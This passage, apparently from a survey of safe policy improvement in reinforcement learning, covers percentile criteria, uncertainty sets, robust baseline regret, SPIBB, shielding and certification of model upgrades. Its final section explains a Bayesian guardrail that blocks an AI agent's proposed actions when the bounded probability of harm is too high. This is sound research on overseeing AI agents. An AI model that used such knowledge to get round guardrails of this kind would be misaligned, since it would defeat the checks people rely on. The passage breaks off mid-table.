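Waiting is cheaper on average, but repair is the better of these two policies under the percentile criterion. Owning many machines doesn't remove the risk of waiting, because they all share the same unknown average cost. The factory can do slightly better by leaving about 4% of the machines alone. This lowers the average cost by 0.4 and barely increases the uncertainty, so the 95% level falls to 103.0.

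### Comparing with the policy in use

The posterior guarantee for an update compares it with the baseline instead of a fixed level. A designer who wants the largest dependable improvement can combine that comparison with the percentile criterion:

maximise y over π′ and y, subject to P( ρ(π′, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the factory now repairs every worn machine. Waiting instead would save 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 20.1. The posterior probability that waiting saves anything is 69%, so the factory keeps its baseline.

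The calculation has to compare both policies in the same environment. Suppose the baseline earns 10 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and the update earns exactly 1 more in every possible environment. The update's 5th percentile is 7.7, so it would fail a fixed floor of 10 even though it is certain to improve on the baseline.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

Delage and Mannor showed that finding the best policy under the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The criterion lets a policy fall short in 5% of environments, and different policies fall short in different ones, so finding the best policy also requires choosing the environments in which it may fall short.

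Checking one proposed update is much easier, so the hardness result is a much bigger problem for whoever designs the update than for whoever reviews it. The reviewer can draw 1,000 environments from the posterior, calculate how both policies perform in each, and find the fraction in which the update performs better. If the true probability is 95%, this fraction will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points.

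The design problem also becomes manageable in some cases. If only the rewards are uncertain and they follow a normal distribution, as in the factory calculation, standard software can find the best policy efficiently. For uncertain transition probabilities, which govern how the environment moves from one state to the next, Delage and Mannor use an approximation. It starts from a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta family to more than two outcomes. It then chooses the policy that maximises

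F(π) = p₀ᵀV̂ + γ² p₀ᵀX̂Q̂V̂

Here p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state, and V̂ is what the policy's performance from each state would be if the posterior average transition probabilities were correct. The second term corrects for estimation errors that compound over many steps. In that term, Q̂ reflects the posterior uncertainty, X̂ adds up future visits to each state, and γ is the weight on next-period rewards.

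The resulting policy falls short of the best percentile by an amount of order 1/√(δN*), where N* is the number of observations for the least-observed combination of state and action. If the logs never include some action, N* is zero and the bound is useless. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% while keeping the same bound takes five times as much data.

F approximates average performance and does not depend on δ, so a designer who asks for 99% confidence gets the same policy as one who asks for 60%. Using F works when there is enough data that optimizing the average and optimizing the percentile give nearly the same policy, which is also when a safety criterion matters least.

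### From posterior samples to an uncertainty set

Another approach converts the posterior into an uncertainty set and passes it to a robust planner, an algorithm that finds the policy with the best worst-case performance. The set has to leave out some environments that are possible but improbable. With a Dirichlet prior, the posterior never rules out any transition probabilities, so a set of all possible environments would be too large to be useful.

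Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build the set, which they call an ambiguity set, as follows:

1. For each state and action, use the prior and the data to compute a posterior over the probabilities of the next state.
2. Draw 1,000 samples from that posterior and find its mean.
3. Measure the distance from each sample to the mean by adding up the absolute differences in probability.
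4. Choose the smallest radius that leaves out less than a share δ/(SA) of the samples, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.
5. Combine these regions into Ξ, and let the planner find the policy with the best worst case. That worst case is the reported lower bound on performance.

Each region misses the true probabilities with posterior probability at most δ/(SA), so the probability that any of the SA regions misses is at most δ. If none misses, the real environment belongs to Ξ, and the policy does no worse there than its worst case over Ξ.

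Step 4 depends on very few samples. One of Petrik and Russell's tests has 20 states, two actions and a confidence level of 90%, so the permitted share is 0.25%. With 1,000 samples, the two or three most distant ones determine the radius. Petrik and Russell assume there are enough samples to make the sampling error negligible.

The frequentist version of the set has the same shape, but its radius comes from a concentration inequality:

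radius = √( (2/n) × ln(SA × 2^S / δ) )

With three states, one action, ten observations and δ at 10%, the radius is 1.05, more than half the maximum possible distance of 2 between two probability distributions. The 2^S term makes the radius larger as the number of states grows. Petrik and Russell calculate that the dataset has to grow roughly with the square of the number of states to maintain the same confidence.

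### Why credible regions are larger than necessary

A credible region is a set that contains the truth with a stated posterior probability. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, use an action with three possible outcomes to illustrate the problem. Two outcomes give a reward of 0.25, and the third gives a reward of −1. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), so the expected probability is about 48% for each good outcome and about 5% for the bad one.

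Most of the uncertainty is about how the probability divides between the two good outcomes, which makes no difference to the payoff. A credible region with the standard shape must be wide enough to cover this uncertainty, and it extends equally far towards the bad outcome. At 80% confidence, the guaranteed return is only −0.06. Behzadian and colleagues reshape the region to be narrow in the direction that affects the payoff, which raises the guaranteed return to 0.16 while keeping the volume about the same.

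The marginal posterior for the bad outcome's probability is Beta(1, 20), which puts that probability below 7.7% with 80% posterior probability. The return is then at least 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077 = 0.15. This is the exact percentile, so the reshaped set loses almost nothing in this example.

Petrik and Russell explain that credible regions are larger than necessary because they protect every policy and cover every possible way of valuing the next states, although the operator will deploy only one policy and the planner will end up using only one set of values. Their second method, RSVF, starts with estimated values for the states, builds a small set that is safe for those values, and solves the planning problem. If the solution implies values for which the set is not safe, RSVF adds them to the list of values the set must be safe for and repeats these steps. The loop may never finish, so the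 algorithm can fall back on credible regions.

### How the sets performed

In their simplest experiment, Petrik and Russell considered one action that could lead to any of five states worth 1 to 5, with a uniform prior and 95% confidence. Over 200 simulated datasets, the lower bounds from the frequentist sets and from the credible regions were never too high. The bounds from RSVF were too high about 5% of the time, which is the rate the confidence level allows, and were the closest of the three to the true optimum. Planning with the average model gave even closer estimates but no useful protection against overestimation.

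On RiverSwim, a small test problem, credible regions with a uniform prior were only slightly better than frequentist sets, while RSVF was clearly better. Credible regions had a larger advantage when the prior was informative, as in a model of a growing population that a manager can treat. None of the robust methods gave a bound that was too high in either problem, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary.

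Petrik and Russell gave the frequentist sets in these tests an advantage by assuming that any transition missing from the data was impossible, which made the sets smaller. That assumption is risky if the missing transition is a rare disaster. The Bayesian methods also had an advantage in the single-action tests, because the true environment came from the same prior that the methods used.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that reshaping credible regions cannot, in general, keep them from being too large. With plenty of data, any credible region is too wide in at least one direction, by a factor that grows with the number of states. At the 95% level, the formula gives about 1.9 for 5 states and 5.0 for 50.

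The paper's own algorithm takes the low percentile of the next step's value directly from the posterior samples for each state and action, using an error level of δ/S, rather than building a set. The table gives the 5th percentile of performance on test environments in three simulated problems: swimming up a river, managing stock and controlling pests.

| Method | River, 5 states | Stock, 30 states | Pests, 50 states |
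|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile at each step | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Credible region, optimised shape | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Credible region, standard shape | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Frequentist set | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

The Bayesian methods' scores on the river problem are too close to rank. On the stock problem, another method in the paper scored slightly higher, at 460.6. The advantage over optimised regions is clear only on the pest problem. Like Petrik and Russell's single-action tests, the comparison assumes that the prior is correct, because Lobo and colleagues drew the test environments from the same posterior as the training ones.

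### What 95% means over many updates

A posterior guarantee is about one update and one dataset. It also implies something about frequencies, provided that the environments really do come from the prior. Call an update bad if it does worse than the baseline, and suppose that the operator deploys only when P(bad | D) ≤ δ. Adding up over all datasets gives

P(deploy and bad) = Σ_D P(D) × P(bad | D) ≤ δ × P(deploy)

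where the sum covers only the datasets that lead to deployment. Dividing by P(deploy) gives

P(bad | deploy) ≤ δ

So at most 5% of the deployed updates are bad. People often mistakenly think a frequentist guarantee means this. The derivation holds regardless of how the operator chose the candidate or when the trials stopped, as long as the posterior uses all the data.

The guarantee bounds the probability of a false approval averaged over environments, so the probability can be much higher in some of them. If an environment has prior probability w, the bound there is only δ/w. With δ = 5%, this bound is at least 1 for any environment with a prior probability of 5% or less, so it places no limit on false approvals there.

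Now suppose that environments come from a different distribution q, while the assessor still uses the prior p. Let C be the largest value of q(M)/p(M), the factor by which the prior most underestimates any environment. Then

P_q(deploy and bad) = Σ_M (q(M)/p(M)) × p(M) × P(deploy and bad | M) ≤ C × δ

In the earlier queue of 1,000 updates, 95% were unacceptable. Suppose the assessor knows the two failure rates, 1.1% and 0.1%, but believes that the two kinds of update are equally common. After 300 clean trials, an update has a 4.7% posterior probability of being unacceptable, so the assessor deploys it. The prior underestimates the share of unacceptable updates by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so false approvals can make up at most 9.5% of submissions. Their actual share is 3.4%.

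But 48% of the deployed updates are bad, because the bound limits false approvals only as a share of all submissions. Their share of deployments is at most Cδ times the deployment rate the prior predicts (39% here) divided by the actual rate (7%), which gives 52%.

If the prior gives the true environment no weight, C is infinite and nothing follows. An assessor who is certain that no update fails more than 1% of the time will still be certain of this after 30 failures in 300 trials, because Bayes' rule cannot restore a possibility that the prior excluded. Modelling assumptions can exclude possibilities less visibly. A model that assumes independent trials gives no weight to clustered failures, and one that assumes a fixed environment gives no weight to a collapse like the one in the hotel company's click rate.

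### Approval without a test

Return to the requirement that an update fail in at most 1% of cases, and suppose that the assessor's prior is Beta(1, 299). Its mean is 0.33%, which may sound reasonable for an update to a system that already works well. Before any trials,

P(p ≤ 1%) = 1 − 0.99^299 = 95.05%

The update already meets the 95% requirement, so the rule allows it to be deployed without a test. With the same prior, the rule would also allow all 1,000 updates in the queue, including the 950 unacceptable ones.

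The prior is equivalent to starting from a uniform prior and then seeing 298 clean trials. Counting those trials is sensible if someone has run them on a nearly identical version. But the formula gives the same posterior probability if the prior only expresses confidence in the developers and stands in for evidence that nobody has collected.

If the first trial failed, the verdict would change: the probability of safety would drop to 80%, and it would take 173 clean trials to raise it back above 95%. But the rule doesn't require any trials, so this failure would first appear after deployment.

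### Protecting against a bad prior

One response is to use a sceptical prior, such as the Beta(2, 50) of the 300-trial example, which requires more clean trials before an update counts as safe. This also makes a good update less likely to pass. An update that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of completing the 298 clean trials that a uniform prior requires, but only a 12% chance of completing the 422 that Beta(2, 50) requires.

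A prior can also require a lot of evidence to rule out one danger and little to rule out another. With a Beta(2, 50) prior, it takes a lot of evidence to conclude that a failure rate is below 1%, but rates above 10% start with a probability of only 3%, compared with 90% under the uniform prior.

Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different priors. After 300 clean trials, the probability of safety is 86.6% with Beta(2, 50), 95.1% with the uniform prior and 99.8% with Beta(1, 299). Reporting all three shows that the decision depends on the prior, but doesn't settle which prior to use. Finding the prior belief at which the decision changes can be more helpful. In the queue example, deployment after 300 clean trials is justified if no more than 52% of submissions are unacceptable. A developer with records of past updates may be able to judge whether the share is above or below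 52%, even without knowing it exactly.

A more formal method, like the one Salako and Muhammad propose for software, requires the guarantee to hold for every prior in a set. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, represent what is known about the environment as nested sets, each with its own confidence level, and allow every distribution consistent with them. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) applies a related idea to machine replacement with uncertain maintenance costs, using several kinds of set, including distributions within a stated distance of an estimated one. Kim (2016), in *Robust Control of Partially Observable Failing Systems*, also studies maintenance, where the decision maker fears that the Bayesian model itself is wrong.

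The set needs limits because, if it allows every prior, it includes one that is certain the failure rate is 1.1%, and no amount of clean testing can meet the criterion under that prior. With suitable limits, the extra protection can be equivalent to a stricter error level. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* proves a result of this kind for uncertain rewards. Similarly, the bound Cδ means that an assessor who thinks the prior could underestimate the probability of some environments by a factor of C can use δ/C in place of δ.

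This correction can be much too cautious. Suppose the assessor uses a uniform prior, but real failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 5%. Then C is 20, the error level falls to 0.25%, and the required number of clean trials doubles from 298 to 596. The original rule would have been fine, since false approvals would make up only 0.3% of submissions and just under 5% of deployments. The uniform prior wrongly puts most of its weight on failure rates above 5%, but 298 clean trials rule those out anyway.

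None of these changes to the prior corrects a model that treats dependent trials as independent. Statisticians sometimes give dependent data less weight by raising the data's probability under each environment to a power below one. If 300 trials are 30 scenarios run ten times each, a power of 0.1 makes them count as 30. The uniform prior then gives a 27% probability of safety instead of 95%. The assessor still has to know, or guess, how strongly the trials depend on one another.

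Predictive checks compare the data with the prior's predictions. Under Beta(1, 299), the probability of five or more failures in 300 trials is 3%, so such a result would cast doubt on the prior. An update with a 5% failure rate would almost certainly produce at least five failures, but one with a 1.1% failure rate would do so only 24% of the time.

These checks can also favour a less safe prior. A record of 300 clean trials has a probability of 0.3% under the uniform prior, 2% under Beta(2, 50) and 50% under Beta(1, 299), so it counts against the first two priors and favours the third, under which the update would have been approved without a test. This happens because the checks measure how well a prior predicted the data, not whether approval under that prior required enough evidence.

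As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* explains, PAC-Bayesian methods give bounds that hold even if the prior is wrong. The bounds depend on the observed results and on how far the chosen policy departs from what the prior favours, so they are tighter when the prior is good. The guarantee is frequentist, so the assessor can no longer say that this particular update is 95% likely to be safe. When the survey appeared in 2016, work on these methods was mostly theoretical, with few experiments.

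## Safety as the worst case over a set of environments

A posterior guarantee depends on how the assessor weights the possible environments. The set-based definition instead requires the update to do no worse than the baseline in every environment in a set Ξ, without weighting them. Petrik and colleagues turned this definition into a method for choosing a new policy using old logs and an imperfect model.

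### From an estimated model to a set

The method starts by estimating how often each action leads from one state to another. Suppose a website sent a discount to 100 lapsed customers and 30 of them came back, so the estimated probability of return is 30%. The method then places an error ball around the estimate, which contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the estimate add up to at most e. If e is 0.2, the probability of return can be anywhere from 20% to 40%, because changing it by 0.1 also changes the probability of not returning by 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Ξ consists of all environments whose transition probabilities lie inside their balls.

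The new policy is the solution of

maximise over π: the minimum over M in Ξ of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

A policy's score is its smallest gain over the baseline across the set of environments. Petrik and colleagues call maximising this score "minimising robust baseline regret", where regret is the amount by which the new policy falls short of the baseline. The baseline always scores zero, so the best score can't be negative. If no policy scores above zero, the operator keeps the baseline.

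This method can follow a new rule in states where the logs support it and copy the baseline elsewhere, whereas the 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues accepts or rejects a whole policy.

### Comparing both policies in the same environment

Petrik and colleagues give an example with two possible environments. The new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a well-understood state. Both policies then reach a second state, where they take the same action and either lose 10 or gain 10.

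| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | −9 | 11 |
| Baseline | −10 | 10 |
| Gain | 1 | 1 |

The new policy is better by 1 whichever environment is real. A more common test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, and rejects the update. The baseline would fail this test against itself, since −10 is less than 10. The test never approves a policy that does worse than the baseline somewhere in Ξ, but it can reject arbitrarily large improvements.

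The best solution may also have to choose at random. Suppose the baseline earns 2 in environment A and 1 in environment B. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each improves on the baseline in only one environment, so each has a worst-case gain of zero, and an operator limited to deterministic rules could not guarantee any improvement. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gains half a point on average in both environments.

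### Hard to find and hard to check

Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy and finding the worst environment for a single proposed policy are both NP-hard. The worst environment is the one whose transitions hurt the new policy most relative to the baseline. Because the two policies may pass through the same states, one can't choose the worst transitions for each state separately.

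A reviewer can't confirm that an update is safe throughout an uncertainty set by sampling environments, though sampling works for a posterior. One bad environment is enough to reject the update, but failing to find one proves little, because the worst environment may not be in the sample.

The problem becomes tractable if the baseline's own transitions are known exactly. The baseline then performs the same in every environment in Ξ, and the problem reduces to the robust planning problem of the previous section, known as a robust Markov decision process. Petrik and colleagues use this as an approximation, setting the error to zero for every action the baseline takes. They argue that the baseline usually generates the logs, so its transitions are the best known.

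The approximation can allow a bad update. If the model estimates the baseline's performance as 10 when it is 12, a new policy that earns 11 looks like an improvement but earns 1 less than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues add that if the baseline takes each action at least some of the time, the approximation sets every error to zero and treats the estimated model as exact.

Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on two simulated problems. In the first, a website guides customers through stages of interaction, and the baseline policy doesn't account for how satisfied they are. With few samples, the policy that looked best in the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline. The approximation produced a policy that followed the baseline where the model was poor and still outperformed the baseline overall.

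In the second problem, the owner of a battery buys and sells electricity. The physics of the battery is well understood, so the only uncertainty was in how the price moved among ten levels, rather than in the transitions for 1,000 combinations of state and action. The approximation did best in most cases.

These results are averages over either 40 or five runs, so they show little about how often an update did worse than the baseline. In the website problem, a random policy collected the data, so the usual reason for trusting the baseline's transitions did not apply.

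### How a set gets a probability

A probability enters when the error balls come from data. Petrik and colleagues set each radius with the concentration inequality behind the frequentist sets of the previous section, and show that the resulting Ξ contains the true environment M with probability at least 1 − δ over random datasets. This coverage carries over to decisions:

P_D( some policy is safe throughout Ξ but worse than π_b in M ) ≤ P_D( M ∉ Ξ ) ≤ δ

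If M belongs to Ξ, any policy that is safe throughout Ξ is also safe in M. The algorithm can therefore approve an unsafe policy only if M lies outside Ξ, and whether it does is unaffected by which policies the algorithm considers. The algorithm can search a million policies on the same data without splitting the data or tightening δ, whereas the methods of Thomas and colleagues must do one or the other. Sets built from a posterior work in the same way, except that their coverage depends on the prior.

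Petrik and colleagues also allow the errors to come from knowledge of the domain. A set chosen purely by judgement, such as an engineer's list of driving scenarios, has no coverage probability. An assessor can say that the list is 95% likely to be complete, but that figure is a personal belief, not the result of a procedure with a known error rate. If the set omits the true environment, there is no guaranteed limit on the loss.

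Some judgements need no probability because the set includes every possible environment. In the earlier example, the set included every mix of routine and rare cases.

### The price of coverage

Coverage is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The chosen policy can still be an improvement in the true environment when Ξ does not contain that environment. The method nevertheless requires Ξ to cover every transition, including those that don't affect the decision.

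In the example with routine and rare cases, the set had to cover both failure rates at once, which took 368 trials without a failure in each group. A direct test needs only 299 in each. If one group's failure rate is above 1%, that group has less than a 5% chance of completing its 299 trials without a failure, and the update cannot pass unless it does. Requiring the other group to pass as well can only lower the chance of approval. The extra 69 trials per group give simultaneous limits on both rates, which the operator could use for other decisions.

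Modeling the whole environment takes much more data. In a problem with 25 states, four actions and δ at 5%, an action that appears 12 times or fewer in some state has an error ball with a radius of at least 2, the maximum distance. Ξ then allows that action to lead anywhere. Reducing the radius to 0.1 takes about 5,000 observations of that action in that state.

Real logs are seldom so complete. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) reports that the data almost always lack some combination of state and action, even in very small problems. In Laroche and colleagues' experiments, the safety test for robust planning failed every time, so an operator who applied it would never have changed the policy.

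They reported the untested policies anyway. On a five-by-five board, the robust planner stayed in the middle, where data were plentiful, and did not head for the goal. It maximised its own worst-case performance instead of its worst-case gain over the baseline, so its objective did not favour copying a baseline that did reach the goal.

### Changing only what the logs support

Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), does not search for a worst case. It counts how often each state-action pair (an action taken in a particular state) appears in the logs. If a pair's count is below a threshold N∧, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. For all other pairs, it relies on the estimated model.

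Suppose the baseline shows offer A to 60% of customers in some state, offer B to 30% and offer C to 10%. The logs contain 60 examples of A, 30 of B and 4 of C, and N∧ is 10. Offer C stays at 10%, however good or bad its four results were. The other 90% goes to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π′, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ

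where

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N∧) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain

V is a limit on the size of the total reward, and γ, S and A are as before. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. The permitted loss ζ resembles a non-inferiority margin, but it is calculated rather than fixed in advance. The guarantee is frequentist because the formula comes from a concentration inequality and needs no prior, although Laroche and colleagues start from a posterior constraint and describe their bounds as Bayesian.

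### Two million visits or seven

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues calculated how large the threshold N∧ must be for a useful guarantee. Their test problem, Wet Chicken, has 25 states and involves a person in a boat who earns more the closer they drift to a waterfall, but has to start again after going over it. The baseline scores about 30 and the best policy 43. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 8 points with 95% confidence requires an N∧ of about two million, but Scholl and colleagues used 7 in their performance comparison.

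With N∧ at 7, the formula gives a maximum loss of about 4,300 points, minus the estimated gain, in a problem where every policy scores between 0 and 80. The theorem still holds, but it rules out no possible loss. Laroche and colleagues used values of N∧ between 5 and 20 in their experiments, where N∧ is a setting to tune and the evidence for safety comes from the test results.

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, narrowed the gap. They treat an action with many possible outcomes as a chain of steps with two outcomes each, which removes the 2^S from the formula. With 100 states, four actions, V at 1, γ at 0.95, a permitted loss of 0.1 and δ at 10%, the required number of visits per pair falls from about 100 million to about 21 million. A second bound, based on a uniform prior, lowers the number further, but it stays above 10 million, which Wienhöft and colleagues call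 infeasible. Their tighter formulas still allow a lower threshold for the same ζ, and on one benchmark this let SPIBB start improving with about half as much data.

### How SPIBB performed

Laroche and colleagues repeated their main experiments 100,000 times and judged safety by the average of the worst 1% of runs. On the five-by-five board, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Optimising the estimated model beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the logs contained only one or two examples of them, and the planner chose actions whose results were good by chance. SPIBB was safe except at low thresholds on the smallest datasets.

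A variant of SPIBB can take a poorly observed action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. In the example above, it could drop offer C altogether. The variant was safer than the original and usually scored higher, although the theorem doesn't cover it. It relies on the baseline's usual actions being better than average, and it lost its advantage when a random policy collected the data.

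Laroche and colleagues also generated random environments with 50 states. When the baseline was close to optimal, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was poor, optimising the estimated model did better, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. The comparisons included the importance-sampling method of Thomas and colleagues. Laroche and colleagues set its error level to 90% because it performed best there, but at that level it has almost no guarantee either.

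For a simulated helicopter, the researchers combined SPIBB with a neural network. Because exact states almost never recur in this task, the researchers replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the logs contain. The standard network did much worse than the baseline. With a threshold of 8 or more, the SPIBB version beat the baseline even in the worst 10% of 300 runs. The evidence for this version is only experimental, because the theorem covers exact counts in a finite problem.

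SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities, which may be unknown when people made the decisions, as in medicine. Simão and colleagues estimate them from the logs. If the original guarantee has error level δ, the new one has δ + 2δ′, where δ′ allows for errors in the estimated baseline. The permitted loss also grows, by an amount that shrinks as the logs get longer. In their experiments, estimating the baseline reduced performance only slightly.

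### A safety proof that failed

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the strict threshold with a budget, so the policy can change a little even where data are scarce. Scholl and colleagues showed that the safety proof for this method, Soft-SPIBB, is unsound.

The proof assumes that uncertainty grows by less than a factor of 1/γ from one step to the next. When γ is 0.95, the limit is 1.05. If 100 visits to one state lead equally often to two others, each of those has only 50 visits. Because error shrinks with the square root of the count, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 1.41. Scholl and colleagues found no randomly generated test problem with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held.

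Adding a constraint made the method provably safe again. On the Wet Chicken benchmark, where the baseline scored 29.5, the repaired method guaranteed a score of only 21.5. With a million steps of data, the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a tighter inequality. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs, although the target was 99%, so it was probably looser than necessary.

Later work tries to reduce the amount of data needed or to handle larger problems. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment, much as the battery example did. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note that existing guarantees mostly cover small problems with fixed datasets. Their method uses neural networks and keeps collecting data while it learns, limiting each update to policies near the current one. On 57 Atari games, it matched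 or exceeded the performance of PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

### Shielding the baseline as well

SPIBB is only as safe as the policy it falls back on. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds an absolute requirement. Someone first labels some states as unsafe and others as targets. The algorithm uses the logs to put an interval around every transition probability, so that the resulting set of environments contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For each action, it calculates the worst-case probability over this set of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. A shield then blocks every action for which this probability exceeds a threshold.

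Suppose an action led to an unsafe state in 5 of 100 logged cases and to a target in the rest. If the algorithm divides a 10% error level among 1,000 transitions, the margin is 22 percentage points and the worst-case failure probability is 27%. A shield with a 20% threshold blocks the action. With 1,000 logged cases and the same failure rate, the worst case would be 12% and the shield would allow the action.

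The shield also removes blocked actions from the baseline and shares their probability equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves on this modified baseline, so its guarantee no longer refers to the policy actually in use.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, with SPIBB thresholds of 3 to 7. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets almost never fell in, but they never reached the goal either.

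The guarantee assumes that someone knows which transitions are possible, and the logs aren't enough to confirm that judgement about the set. It also doesn't count risk already taken. A 20% threshold allows an action with a 10% risk if a safe path follows it, but a policy that takes five such actions in a row has a 41% chance of entering an unsafe state.

### Model upgrades over slices of data

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, apply a similar requirement to upgrades of machine learning models. They divide the test data into predefined slices, such as languages or groups of customers. On each slice, the new model must not perform worse than the old one by more than that slice's stated tolerance. If there isn't enough evidence that it meets this requirement, the old model stays in use. If the new model does meet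 it, its average drop in performance over any mix of slices is also no more than the largest tolerance.

The requirement resembles a worst case over a set, but the guarantee is frequentist and limits the probability of releasing a model that exceeds the tolerance in at least one slice. Each slice can be tested at the full 5% error level, for the same reason that 299 trials per group were enough above. Searching over candidates, however, requires a correction. In a simulation with 100 harmful candidates, the procedure released one of them 97.5% of the time without the correction and 3.0% of the time with it. A set that covers the true environment needs no such correction, because it already accounts for every state-action pair.

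Zhang and colleagues also simulated a rule that releases a model unless a test detects significant harm. With 32 slices of 512 examples each, and one slice slightly beyond its tolerance, this rule released the harmful model in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required evidence of acceptable performance in every slice released it in 2.6%.

In tests on images of handwritten digits, the stricter approach kept the old model every time. Each digit had only about 36 test examples, and the tolerance was 3 percentage points. At a 5% error level, the concentration inequality subtracted about 41 points from the observed difference, so a new model would have had to beat the old one by about 38 points on every digit. This was impossible because the old model already classified about 95% of the images correctly.

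## A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

Petrik and Russell built uncertainty sets from a posterior, but the coverage of those sets depended on the prior being right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derived a bound that only requires the prior to give the true hypothesis some weight, though the operator has to be more cautious if that weight is small.

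The bound is meant for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is above a limit C. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. A theory here is a candidate environment M that assigns a probability to every observation and to harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the candidate theories is correct. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm fails if most theories disagree with the correct one. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one, but using it would let a single implausible theory block every action. Their method therefore uses the highest estimate among theories that remain plausible given the data.

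The bound combines all three definitions of safety. The posterior determines which theories are plausible, and the bound is the worst case over those theories. The guarantee is frequentist because the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over random datasets, if the true theory has enough prior weight.

The method also works for updates if the action is deploying π′ and the harm is ρ(π′, M) < ρ(π_b, M). The probability of harm under each theory is then either zero or one, so the guardrail approves π′ only if it does at least as well as π_b under every theory in the plausible set Ξ.

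### Why the true theory keeps some weight

Let w be the posterior weight of the true theory. After an observation z, Bayes' rule gives

new w = w × P*(z) / P̄(z)

where P*(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and P̄(z) is its average probability under all the theories, weighted by the posterior. Since z really does come from the true theory, the expected inverse weight is

E[1/new w] = Σ_z P*(z) × P̄(z) / (w × P*(z)) = (1/w) × Σ_z P̄(z) ≤ 1/w

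The sum covers the observations that are possible under the true theory. P* cancels, and the average probabilities add up to at most 1. So the inverse weight never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 50% and gives outcome A a probability of 80%, while its only rival gives A 40%. If A occurs, the true theory's weight rises to 67%. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 25%. The inverse of the weight starts at 2, then falls to 1.5 with probability 80% or rises to 4 with probability 20%, so its expected value is still 2.

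Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how high a nonnegative supermartingale is likely to climb. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a stock that never makes money on average. The chance that its price ever reaches 20 times the purchase price is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise an investor could profit on average by selling at that point. The inverse weight starts at 1/P(i*), where P(i*) is the true theory's prior weight. It has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times that value, so

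P_D( w ≥ δ × P(i*) at all times ) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and δ is 5%. The inverse of its weight starts at 100 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000. The weight therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying above 0.05%, however much data arrives.

This limit is nearly as tight as possible. Suppose the true theory gives some event a 5% probability, a rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the event happens, the true theory's weight drops from 0.01 to 0.000505 and stays there.

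### From posterior weights to a bound on harm

Let w_i be the posterior weight of theory i, h_i its probability of harm from the proposed action, and h* the probability under the true theory. The true theory is one of the candidates, so w × h* can't exceed the largest w_i × h_i. Dividing by w, which is probably at least δ × P(i*), gives the weak bound:

h* ≤ max_i (w_i × h_i) / (δ × P(i*))

Dividing by 0.0005 multiplies by 2,000, so this bound is often too large to be useful. If a theory has 90% of the weight and assigns harm a probability of 0.1%, the bound is at least 1.8, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. To show that harm is at most 1% likely, a theory with 99% of the weight would have to assign harm a probability below about 1 in 200,000.

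The stronger bound avoids this multiplication. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight, heaviest first, and keeps the nth theory if

w_n ≥ α × (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

where α is a number below δ × P(i*). The sum is never more than 1, so any theory with a weight of at least α stays in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, this includes the true theory at all times, and then

h* ≤ the largest h_i in the set

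for every proposed action. Here is an example with α just under 0.0005:

| Posterior weight | In the plausible set | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.1% |
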